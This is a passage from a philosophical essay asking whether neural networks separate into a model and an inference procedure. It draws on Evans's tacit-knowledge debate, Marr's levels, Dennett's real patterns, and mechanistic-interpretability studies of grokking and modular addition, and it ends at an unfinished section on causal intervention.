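Near-decomposability also helps explain Anderson's odd conclusion about codes. How strongly two memory stores affect each other depends on the links between them, and reformatting each store separately doesn't change those links. He reports experiments in which verbal descriptions and faces interfered with each other in memory, apparently according to the same principles. This is some evidence against two insulated stores, whatever their format, but it isn't decisive, because two stores that share a retrieval process might also interfere with each other.

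A model and an inference procedure may not have to be nearly decomposable parts. In a medical expert system, the program constantly consults its file of facts and can't answer anything without it, whereas a room in Simon's building would stay much the same for an hour if the rest of the building disappeared. Weak interaction can't be a requirement, because the file and the program interact strongly and are still the clearest example of a model and an inference procedure.

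Speed of change may be a better criterion, but it doesn't help to decide whether the weights of a Go-playing network hold knowledge of good positions or a method for finding them. The division it draws is real enough. The file changes when engineers update it, while the program's working memory changes many times during a single answer. Simon's building also has slow and fast changes. So does a typical neural network, whose weights change in training and then stay fixed while each input sets off a new pattern of activity. But this puts every weight on the slow side, and so counts all of them as model.

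A realist who wants to show that the weights themselves divide into a model and an inference procedure needs something closer to Pylyshyn's test for the 40 rules. Engineers can correct one fact in the expert system's file without changing the program, however often the program reads that file. The corresponding evidence for a network would be a change to one piece of its supposed model that alters every answer that depends on that piece but doesn't affect how the network reasons.

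## Two grammars for the same hundred sentences and Marr's levels of explanation

Philosophers of language have also asked how anyone could tell which of two equivalent sets of rules a person uses. Noam Chomsky held that speakers have *tacit knowledge* of grammar, meaning that its rules guide what they say even though they can't state them. In 1970 W. V. Quine objected that different grammars can allow the same sentences, so a speaker's behaviour fits all of them equally well. If a speaker could recite the rules of one grammar, that would be some evidence that they use it, but ordinary speakers can't recite any. Budding discusses the same difficulty for neural networks in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). A network's behaviour can conform to many sets of rules although nobody has written any of them into it.

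### A hundred axioms or twenty-one

Gareth Evans answered this challenge in 1981 with a tiny language. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If a is John's name and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald.

A theory of meaning for this language has to give the condition under which each sentence is true. One theory lists all the conditions, which takes 100 axioms. The other has 21 axioms, by Wright's count in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). Ten give the bearer of each name, ten give the condition for each predicate, and the last is a rule of combination: a sentence is true if and only if the bearer of its name meets the condition for its predicate. "Fa is true if and only if John is bald" is an axiom of the first theory, while in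 the second it follows from the axiom for a, the axiom for F and the rule.

Both theories give the same meanings to all 100 sentences. The list describes a speaker with a large model and lookup as the inference procedure, while the 21-axiom theory describes a speaker with a small model, who stores facts about 20 words and works out what the sentences mean.

Evans proposed treating the two theories as different claims about causes. On his account, a speaker who tacitly knows an axiom is disposed to understand certain sentences in a certain way, and the speaker has a separate state for each axiom that causes this behaviour. The list implies 100 such states, while the word-by-word theory implies 20, one for each word. In the word-by-word theory, two states together cause the speaker to understand a sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences.

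These claims lead to different predictions about learning and brain damage. Suppose someone has learned ten sentences that between them contain all 20 words. If they have a state for each word, they should understand the other 90 sentences without further teaching, but if they have a state for each sentence, they have to learn the rest one at a time. If there is a state for each word, brain damage that destroys the state for a should remove ten sentences at once, and damage that destroys the states for both a and F should remove 19. The list theory gives no reason to expect losses to follow words.

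Evans thought a good account of the speaker's brain would be decisive. Wright replied that the evidence about learning and loss would come first, because scientists would use it to decide which account of the brain to accept.

### A memory that can starve

A defender of the list could add an assumption about how memories decay. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case of this kind that Martin Davies worked out in 1987. A speaker stores the memorised list in a 10 × 10 grid of cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells depend on two kinds of nutrient, one for the rows and one for the columns. When the supply to the first row fails, the speaker forgets all ten sentences that contain the name *a*. Evans would have expected this loss from a speaker with a state for each word, but this speaker has only the list.

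Davies objected that the nutrient supply is insensitive to the information in the cells. It would starve the same ten cells whatever they contained. His *common-cause criterion* requires a state that helps to cause the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences and does so because of the information it carries. One way to test for such a state is to see how many corrections a speaker must make after discovering that *a* is really Harry's name. A speaker with a single state for *a* makes one correction, which changes the meaning of ten sentences, while the speaker with the grid has to correct ten cells.

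Revision can also distinguish two theories that both work word by word. Davies considered a theory that builds the rule of combination into the predicates instead of stating it separately. Its axiom for F is "a sentence that joins F to a name is true if and only if the bearer of the name is bald". This theory has 20 axioms and the one with a separate rule has 21, which is the "five per cent difference" in the title of his paper. If the community starts using its sentences to talk about yesterday instead of today, a speaker with a separate rule can adapt by changing that rule, while a speaker without one has to change all ten predicates.

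The two theories differ in where the model ends and the inference procedure begins. In the 21-axiom theory, a general rule operates on stored facts about words, whereas in the 20-axiom theory, each stored item for a predicate includes its own copy of the rule. Although the theories give the same results for every sentence, an observer could find evidence for one of them by watching how speakers adapt. This favors the realist more than anything in the debate about mental images does.

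The blog post suggests that there could be a version of the nutrient story for revision too, and one is easy to construct. If the grid has a copying mechanism that responds to a correction in one cell by making the matching correction throughout its row, the speaker forgets and revises just as the word-by-word theory predicts, but still understands each sentence by consulting that sentence's cell. Davies's criterion still counts this speaker as having a list, because no single state for a is at work when the speaker understands the ten sentences, but an observer now has to look inside to find that out. The copying mechanism must also somehow identify which cells share a name, so a realist could say that the system does contain the grammar, in the part that handles learning.

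### John or John's dog

Wright had a more basic objection. Evans's evidence supports the claim that a single state is involved in understanding every sentence with *a* in it. But one can add that claim to the list of 100 axioms without mentioning what *a* means. The list and the added claim together cover both meanings and causes, so we need not say that the speaker draws on the information that *a* is John's name; perhaps the speaker's dispositions just come in clusters.

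Davies defended Evans with the *mirror constraint*, under which the structure of the theory should match the causal structure of the speaker's abilities. Miller (1997) also defends this constraint in *Tacit Knowledge*. According to the blog post, Miller answers a related worry of Wright's by arguing that a theory which has to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. This seems right, but it doesn't establish which contents belong to the states that the theory mirrors.

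A variation on the example shows that different theories can still fit the same evidence. Suppose each of the ten named people owns exactly one dog. Let a name John's dog, b name Harry's dog, and so on. Let F apply to a dog if and only if its owner is bald, and change the other predicates in the same way. Fa is now true if and only if John's dog has a bald owner, that is, if and only if John is bald. As long as each person keeps the same dog, all 100 sentences are true in the same circumstances as before. The new theory also has 21 axioms, and it predicts the same patterns of learning, loss and revision.

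Quine used substitutions like this to argue that the truth of whole sentences doesn't fix what their words refer to. They work like Anderson's theorem about mental images. The axiom for the name converts John into his dog, and the axiom for the predicate converts the dog back into John. So the common-cause criterion can show that a speaker has a separate item for the name "a", but not what that item stands for. A wider set of tests might help show this. If the speaker looks at John on hearing the name alone, that favours John over the dog, much as examining another patient could help us choose between two medical models that agreed about every patient examined so far.

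The same looseness lies behind two of Wright's other complaints. Evans defined tacit knowledge of a name by what speakers do when they also have tacit knowledge of a predicate, and vice versa. Wright accepted that understanding works roughly like this, but wanted each disposition described independently. He also noticed that Evans had 20 states for 21 axioms. Anyone with the 20 states already understands every sentence, so the 21st axiom, the rule of combination, adds nothing. Davies's revision test would give the rule a role, if speakers really could change it separately.

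### One use or many

Evans denied that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. He compared it to the state of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. The rat's state only leads it to avoid the food, whereas a person who believed the food was poisonous could also warn the family, murder a rival or take small doses to build up resistance. The state for the name *a* resembles the rat's, because it is of use only in speaking and understanding the language. The blog post concludes that such a state isn't knowledge of any kind. Waights Hickman disagrees in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, arguing that speakers have rational access to the semantic principles they know.

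The division into model and inference procedure depends more on how many uses the stored content has than on whether it deserves to be called knowledge. If a state has only one use, we can describe it equally well as the fact "a is John's name" or as the instruction "on hearing a, think of John". The fact sounds like part of a model and the instruction like part of a procedure. When several procedures depend on the same state, describing it as a fact is simpler, because otherwise we need a separate instruction for each procedure. Even Evans's speaker both talks and listens, which gives the realist a little support.

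### The cash register

Wright preferred to start with a design problem. He suggested that to explain how pigeons get home, we would first write a program that could guide a device with a pigeon's senses, and then investigate how pigeons embody it. We wouldn't have to suppose that pigeons believe the program. A pigeon's individual states wouldn't have to match the program's axioms one to one either, though Miller argues that Wright's proposal presupposes the mirror constraint.

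The neuroscientist David Marr had already given a general scheme for such explanations in *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The *computational level* covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The *algorithmic level* covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps by which it gets from one to the other. The *implementation level* covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

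Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts his explanation of why it adds, which appeals to what we expect of shopping. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier scans the goods, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. Addition satisfies all these expectations, unlike multiplication. At the algorithmic level, the register might add decimal digits from the right and carry. At the implementation level, the digits might be positions of metal wheels or voltages on a chip.

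Suppose three cash registers each add two prices below a dollar. One adds decimal digits and carries, another does the same in binary, and the third looks up the answer in a table of all 100 × 100 = 10,000 totals. They are identical at the computational level. A description at that level gives the function f and a reason for computing it, but not a pair (m, I), so it doesn't determine whether a register has a large model and a trivial procedure or a small model and a longer procedure.

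This is easy to forget when the top-level description is itself a probabilistic model. The natural way to specify the symptom classifier's task is with symptom rates and Bayes' rule, but the single artificial neuron did the task for fully examined patients without storing those rates. The model used to specify the task describes patients, and we would need a further argument to show that the device contains a copy of it.

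This fits Bechtel and Shagrir's (2015) reading of Marr, on which a computational-level account has to include facts about things outside the mechanism, namely the environment and the tasks it presents. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes the standard connectionist view, on which a theory of competence such as a grammar can fit an idealised part of a network's behaviour without the network embodying the knowledge in the theory.

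The top level can still be very informative. Ku and colleagues describe researchers who started from the task language models are trained on, predicting the next piece of text, and predicted that the models would do better when the right answer was a common string. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29. The researchers didn't need to know how GPT-4 stores numbers or counts to make this prediction. Ku and colleagues also stress that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the system's departures from the ideal suggest what to look for at the other levels.

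But those departures alone don't show whether the fault is in the model or in the procedure. When researchers asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and the probability of its opposite, the two systematically failed to add up to 1. GPT-4 may have a coherent set of stored probabilities and consult them unreliably, or it may have no coherent set at all. When the researchers asked repeatedly about the same event, the answers varied most for middling probabilities, which fits the first explanation. An average of n random yes/no samples also varies most in the middle, since its variance is p(1 − p)/n, which is greatest at p = 0.5. This is weak evidence, though, because any answers confined between 0 and 1 have less room to vary near the ends.

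### Level 1.5

Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, proposed a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational level (level 1) and algorithmic level (level 2). A level 1.5 description specifies the information a system draws on when it computes a function, but not the steps by which it uses that information.

Evans's speakers all understand the same 100 sentences, so they are alike at level 1. They differ at level 1.5, where one draws on 100 facts about sentences and another on facts about 20 words. Two speakers who both draw on facts about words might still differ at level 2, if one looks up the name first and the other looks up the predicate first.

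Level 1.5 lets a realist claim that a system contains a model without claiming to know the whole algorithm. This claim needs a test for whether a system draws on a piece of information, and Davies's criterion provides one. Suppose the decimal register stores the 100 sums of single digits, and a fault changes its entry for 7 + 8. Every total with 7 above 8 in the cents or ten-cents column then comes out wrong. Each column has 100 such pairs of prices, and one pair belongs to both, so the fault makes 199 of the 10,000 totals wrong. In the register with the big table, a fault in the entry for 7 cents plus 8 cents makes only one total wrong. The registers give the same totals when they work properly, but the difference in their errors shows that they draw on different information.

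By the same test, the artificial neuron in the symptom classifier doesn't draw on any symptom's rate among healthy people, so a realist can fairly say that the 21-number description is false of it at level 1.5.

Peacocke's level is less help with rules. "Carry one when the sum passes nine" could be information that the register draws on or a step in its algorithm. If one part of the register does the carrying in both columns, a single fault in it will affect both, so the rule is a separate item by the common-cause criterion. But we can't use that criterion to decide whether to put the rule in the model or in the inference procedure. We already know what depends on what here, and the remaining choice looks like one of vocabulary.

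### Marr's levels in neural networks

Researchers in machine learning at first applied Marr's levels mainly to methods of training. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied them to a system that learns to play Atari games. They put the goal of maximising reward at the computational level, the learning algorithm at the algorithmic level, and the network's architecture and other software choices at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, pointed out that this leaves out what the trained network represents. Without a way to interpret its internal states, we can only say that its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the whole calculation from input to output. That description fits every network, so it doesn't help us choose between decompositions.

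In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's levels to trained networks as well. They suggest that symbolic systems such as grammars describe the problems that people and networks have to solve, at the computational level, while neural networks increasingly explain how those problems are solved, at the algorithmic level. Their evidence is similar to Evans's, but they draw a weaker conclusion from it. Networks can combine familiar parts in new ways, and about 67% of the sentences generated by the early language model GPT-2 had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. A list of training sentences can't account for this. But Griffiths and colleagues argue that such abilities no longer show that a system uses symbols internally, since neural networks have the same abilities. If so, Evans's learning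 test can rule out the 100-axiom grammar without establishing the 21-axiom one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are much more realist. They argue that a network's learned internal structures contain an explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that the internal states it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own, so matching the outputs is not enough. This standard would distinguish between a network that computes sentence meanings from word meanings and one that stores them all, because the two would go through different internal states. It wouldn't settle whether a state stands for John or his dog, because relabelling the state doesn't change it. A short explanation in terms of names and predicates predicts no numbers until someone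 specifies how these translate into internal states. Research on causal abstraction is partly about which translations to allow.

Neural networks also make it hard to tell which level a description belongs to. A cash register can run the same algorithm on metal wheels or a chip, so it is clear where the algorithm stops and the hardware starts. Ku and colleagues observe that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. Other researchers classify the same multiplications differently, though they don't disagree about any of the numbers in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign the multiplications by a network's weights to the implementation level and say that we know essentially everything about them. Davies and Khakzar treat the calculation made up of those multiplications as the trivial answer at the algorithmic level.

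A conventionalist could reasonably say that the choice of level is a matter of convenience in this case, but the common-cause criterion doesn't depend on that choice. Calling an internal state an algorithm or an implementation doesn't change whether ten answers all rely on it.

Martin Davies doubted that neural networks could satisfy his criterion. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single feature that sends every sentence about coffee through the same process. Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models represent inputs with similar meanings as nearby points in a high-dimensional space, and that may be enough to send them through the same process. Nearness doesn't guarantee this, so the argument depends on experiments in which researchers edited one fact in a language model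 and found that its answers to paraphrased questions usually changed too.

Evans and Davies illustrated the criterion with perfect clusters, so it is unclear how to apply it when sentences only usually change together. Suppose that altering one state in a network changes how it handles eight of the ten sentences that contain the word *a* and three of the other 90. If the network had a state for each word, we would expect the change to affect all ten and none of the others. If it had a list of sentences, we would expect only one sentence to be affected. The word-by-word theory is clearly the better description of this network, but some of the sentences depend on something else, and Budding notes that the same units in a network often take part in several unrelated processes. The criterion doesn't specify how many exceptions a network can have before it no longer counts as drawing on the word.

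## Modular addition in small networks and Dennett's test for real patterns

A description of a network can have exceptions and still seem to capture something true about it. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes a test for when it does. A pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data, even if that description has to include some exceptions. Small networks trained to add numbers are a good test case because they first memorise answers and later compute them.

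### Bars and noise

Dennett's main example is a set of pictures, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on along each row to make five black bars, then added random noise. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, "five bars, except for dots 57 and 88" is a much shorter description.

A pattern can be real even when a quarter of the dots are wrong. Naming one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so naming the 225 wrong dots one by one takes 2,250 bits, more than the 900 bits needed to list every dot. But the most efficient code for the exceptions needs only about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. When half the dots are wrong, even the best code needs 900 bits, so the bars no longer shorten the description and there is no real pattern. On this view, a pattern is real if a shorter description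 exists, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

The second example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every tick, each square's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the square stays as it is. If three are on, the square is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. Applying this rule is enough to predict everything, but there are quicker ways to predict a lot. A *glider* is a shape of five squares that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks, so after 400 ticks it will have moved 100 squares unless something gets in its way. A grid of about 10¹³ squares could contain a working computer that plays chess. Anyone who realised this could predict the grid's future by looking for good chess moves, instead of updating trillions of squares. This takes far less computation, but it doesn't show whether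 the chess program looks its moves up or works them out.

### Jones and Brown

Dennett concedes that two real patterns can compete for the same data. In his example, Jones uses a simple rule that makes many errors, and Brown uses a complicated one that makes few. Both could get rich by betting on the next dot.

Suppose Jones's rule takes 50 bits to state and gets 25% of the dots wrong, while Brown's takes 520 bits and gets 5% wrong. Adding the most efficient list of exceptions brings Jones's description to about 780 bits and Brown's to about 778. With ten times as many dots and the same error rates, Brown's would be less than half as long as Jones's. Dennett accepts that more data will often break a tie, but he sees no reason why it always must. Two rules of equal length that make equally many errors in different places could remain tied however much data is added.

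Dennett thinks this could happen when people interpret each other. Two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same woman, make different predictions about her, and be right equally often. In that case, he holds, no further fact makes one set of beliefs her real ones, although many other interpretations would be wrong. He says the same about machines. Two people might agree exactly on what a device will do but describe it as two different computers, each of which sometimes makes mistakes, and disagree about which outputs are the mistakes. Dennett considers which computer it really is and concludes, "This question has no answer". His view combines conventionalism about some choices with realism about the patterns themselves.

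One problem with the test is that the length of a description depends on the language. Dennett considers giving each picture a short name, and replies that names for all possible pictures would need 900 bits each. But a language can have short names for a few favoured pictures and longer names for the rest. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. That difference hardly matters for huge data sets, but it could easily change which of two descriptions is shorter when one takes 780 bits and the other 778. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) raises a different objection, that data scientists' practice complicates Dennett's view of high-level descriptions as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour.

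The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross are more thoroughly realist. Ladyman explained on Mindscape's *Episode 33* that their book *Every Thing Must Go* takes from Dennett the idea that "to be is to be a real pattern", which covers everything from atoms to economies. IAI's *Coding the Universe* adds that such things exist only at certain scales (there are no atoms at the scale of quarks) but are no less real. To avoid counting every regularity as a thing, Ladyman and Ross also require that a pattern not be redundant, meaning that the description of the world would be incomplete without it. But if two descriptions capture the same regularity, we can drop either one as long as we keep the other. The requirement then doesn't tell us which to keep, and a realist about decompositions needs to make that choice.

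A short description of the data also needn't match the process that produced them. Dennett made a second set of barred pictures by scattering dots around five centres and then repeatedly changing all the dots in a small window to the majority colour. The bars look much the same, but more of their edges are a dot or so out of place. He thinks it can be sensible to ignore this difference, but someone who wants to know whether a network looks up its answers or computes them can't.

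### Memorising 3,830 sums

Adding two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, and a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule takes one line. Like the symptom classifier's table, this one is small enough that the network might actually store it.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network used for language models, on 30% of these pairs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, reports about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%.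 Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

Suppose that before it groks, the network is right on the training pairs and its other answers look random. We could describe all its answers as "addition modulo 113, with exceptions". Specifying which pairs are exceptions takes about 11,000 bits, and listing the wrong answers takes another 61,000. The total of 72,000 is less than the 87,000 needed to list every answer, so by Dennett's test addition is a real pattern in the network's answers, even if it has only memorised the training pairs. The pattern comes from the training data. Once the network answers everything correctly, its answers compress very well, but so would those of a full table. We therefore need to apply the test to the inside of the network to tell a table from a rule.

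### Adding with waves

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that the network eventually uses. It is easiest to follow on a clock, where numbers go up to 12 and 12 counts as 0. To add 10 and 5, give each number an angle of 30° per hour, so that 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network doesn't store angles as such, but their cosines and sines:

cos 300° = 0.5, sin 300° = −0.87

cos 150° = −0.87, sin 150° = 0.5.

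Two school identities then give the cosine and sine of the total angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = −0.43 + 0.43 = 0

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The calculation needs no separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same position.

The network chooses an answer by giving each candidate c a score, the cosine of the difference between the total angle and the angle of c. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours are close behind at 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is worth 150° instead of 30°, helps separate them. The numbers appear in a different order around this circle, and the neighbours of 3 are nearly opposite it.

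| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now scores half as much as the right one. With 113 numbers the need is greater, since on any one circle the closest wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined mainly used five circles. Their *frequencies*, the number of times each one goes around as the input runs from 0 to 113, were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In general, the score for c is roughly a weighted sum of

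cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the five frequencies k. This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores for all 113 candidates on all 12,769 pairs.

### Telling recall from computation

The simplest evidence that the network has a rule is that it correctly answers pairs it wasn't trained on. A list of the training answers wouldn't cover the other 8,939 pairs. However, the network has more than 200,000 weights, enough to hold a full table, and training could conceivably have used a rule to fill one in. So we also need evidence about what happens inside the network when it answers.

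When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, its error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, its error fell by 70%. When they removed the sines and cosines of all five from the output of the network's neurons, the error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give. A table of unrelated answers should not depend so heavily on five frequencies, because its content would be spread over many.

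Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's error on the training pairs and on the test pairs hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its performance on the training pairs. The network was switching from recall to computation on pairs it already got right. I think this would be hard to describe as a change in the observer's convenience.

 

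Training included *weight decay*, a constant pressure toward smaller weights, and the sum of the squared weights fell gradually during the switch. It then fell steeply until about 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorised answers and test accuracy rose sharply. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks didn't grok. For a long period, the network contained both solutions, so whether it is a table or a rule can be a matter of degree. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats these solutions as two circuits within one network and isolates the contribution of the waves mathematically.

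Compression is a more useful criterion when applied to the network itself rather than to its answers. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) estimated how far one can compress a network. Complexity was highest during memorisation and fell as the network generalised, while networks trained without regularisation tended to stay complex. The estimate depends on how much distortion one allows, much as Dennett's bars depend on how many wrong dots one tolerates. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) found a similar fall for modular addition, but on a different task its measure briefly rose again after the network had generalised.

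The choice of coordinates affects whether researchers see waves in a network, so a sceptic could say they found waves because they looked for them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies networks that multiply modulo a prime. These networks seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. But multiplication turns into addition if we write the numbers as powers of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers reordered by their exponents, only a few frequencies matter and the network's method looks like the one for addition. As with the two pendulums, the structure is there but shows only in suitable coordinates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data, without assuming them.

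### Clock and Pizza

So the trained network uses a rule, but more than one rule may use circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. They called the method of adding angles the *Clock*. It has to multiply cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with *attention*, the mechanism that controls how much each input contributes to the next step. When they fixed attention so that both inputs always contributed equally, the networks used a different algorithm.

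The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 5 add to 3, and so do 1 and 2. The midpoint of the first pair lies at an angle of 225° and that of the second at 45°, so both are on the same line through the centre. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line. It can do this by doubling the angle, since 2 × 225° is 450°, which is the same direction as 2 × 45°, or 90°.

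The weakness of this method is that midpoints can be close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is 0.97 from the centre, but that of 10 and 5 is only 0.26 away. Opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint exactly at the centre and give no information at all. In the Pizza, the Clock's score is therefore multiplied by

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|,

where p is the modulus. The score for a correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are, which it doesn't in the Clock.

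Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called *distance irrelevance*. It is near 0 if the distance between the inputs fixes the score of the correct answer and near 1 if distance makes no difference. It was 0.17 for their network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. Another measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares the effects of slightly changing each input's stored position. In the Pizza only the sum of the two positions matters, so both changes should have the same effect. Gradient symmetricity was 99% for fixed attention and 33% for ordinary attention.

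They also cut the networks down to a single circle. The network with fixed attention then failed completely at particular distances between the inputs, as a network using the Pizza algorithm should, and was right on only 32.8% of pairs overall. With three circles it was right on 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. These results don't depend on what anybody finds convenient, and they are good evidence that two networks that give the same answers can work differently.

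But many networks didn't fit either description neatly. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks moved from Pizza to Clock, and some in between may use the Pizza method on some circles and the Clock method on others. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and around 10% of those with two to four layers, passed the test for having circles at all. The rest stored numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examined supposed Pizza networks whose scores were closer to the Clock's. It found that these networks use extra waves at twice the main frequencies, which compensate where the Pizza method is weak.

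### One algorithm or two

Later work by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of an approximate *Chinese remainder theorem* rather than as different algorithms. In the exact theorem, the remainders of a number below 91 after division by 7 and by 13 determine the number. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because no other candidate leaves both. Circles narrow down the candidates approximately. In the clock example, the first circle gives high scores to numbers near 3, the second gives them to a different set, and only 3 gets the highest score on both.

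The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. They compare the abstract algorithm to a method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The two descriptions are compatible because the networks share a strategy but may carry it out differently.

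Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally". They examined the inputs to neurons in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For neurons that shared a frequency, these inputs formed a flat disc, as midpoints do in the Pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention were nearly indistinguishable in where their neurons responded most strongly. The distance between the two groups was about 0.03, where 0 means no difference, compared with 0.29 for the most different pair of architectures.

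This is a serious problem for the claim that there are two sharply separate algorithms, but it doesn't rule out a difference. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to gradient symmetricity, the two groups were 0.78 apart, and the largest distance between any two architectures was 1.35. They also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond to the combined angle, as we would expect from the Clock. The networks seem similar in one respect and noticeably different in another, and whether we count one algorithm or two depends on how finely we divide algorithms.

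This is not quite the kind of tie between patterns that Dennett described, because looking at the neurons changed the argument. The Clock describes the scores of one group of networks fairly well but seems to be wrong about an intermediate step. We still have to choose how much two networks can differ before we call their algorithms different.

### Where the rule keeps its knowledge

Even if everyone agreed on the algorithm, we could divide it into a model and an inference procedure in several ways. Placing 113 numbers on five circles takes 113 × 10 = 1,130 coordinates. We could call these coordinates the model and the rest of the calculation the inference procedure. Or we could call the five frequencies the model and have the procedure start by computing cosines and sines. The first division fits the network better, because the network stores the coordinates in its weights and looks them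 up. The rule therefore still includes a table, which lists the coordinates of each number instead of the sum of each pair.

The single-fault test that distinguished the cash registers should give the same result here. If someone moved the stored position of 10 to that of 11, the network should give wrong answers for all 225 pairs that include a 10. So the realist has a good case that the network stores something about each number.

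The weights that come next are harder to classify. To explain how a Pizza network doubles its angles, Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve. Adding the rectangles approximates an integral, which gives the right wave. Their standard for explanations is much like Dennett's. A good explanation should let us put limits on the neurons' errors without running every case, so a list of what the neurons do on every input doesn't count as understanding them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the neurons of a two-layer network as taking a majority vote among waves. Neither account settles whether the angles built into the neurons are stored content, like a list of points at which to measure the curve, or part of the method of measuring it. Changing one of these angles wouldn't settle it either, because either way of classifying them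 predicts a slight effect on many sums.

The network uses the positions of the numbers only for adding. We can therefore read a stored position as either a fact or an instruction, just as we can with the state for a name in Evans's speaker.

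## A network that computes XOR and the test of causal intervention

When Nanda and colleagues removed five frequencies from a network that adds modulo 113, it could no longer add correctly. This is better evidence that the network uses those frequencies than finding them in it would be. In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward set out a theory of explanation based on this kind of evidence, called *interventionism*. It holds that people explain an event by finding what makes a difference to it, so that they can work out what would have happened if things had been different.

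Interventionism suggests a criterion for realists. A decomposition into a model and an inference procedure is real if changing either part has the effects the decomposition predicts. This criterion doesn't seem to depend on anybody's convenience. But somebody has to decide which physical change to a network counts as changing the model or the inference procedure, and most of the criterion's problems come from that decision.

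### Comparing two pairs of objects

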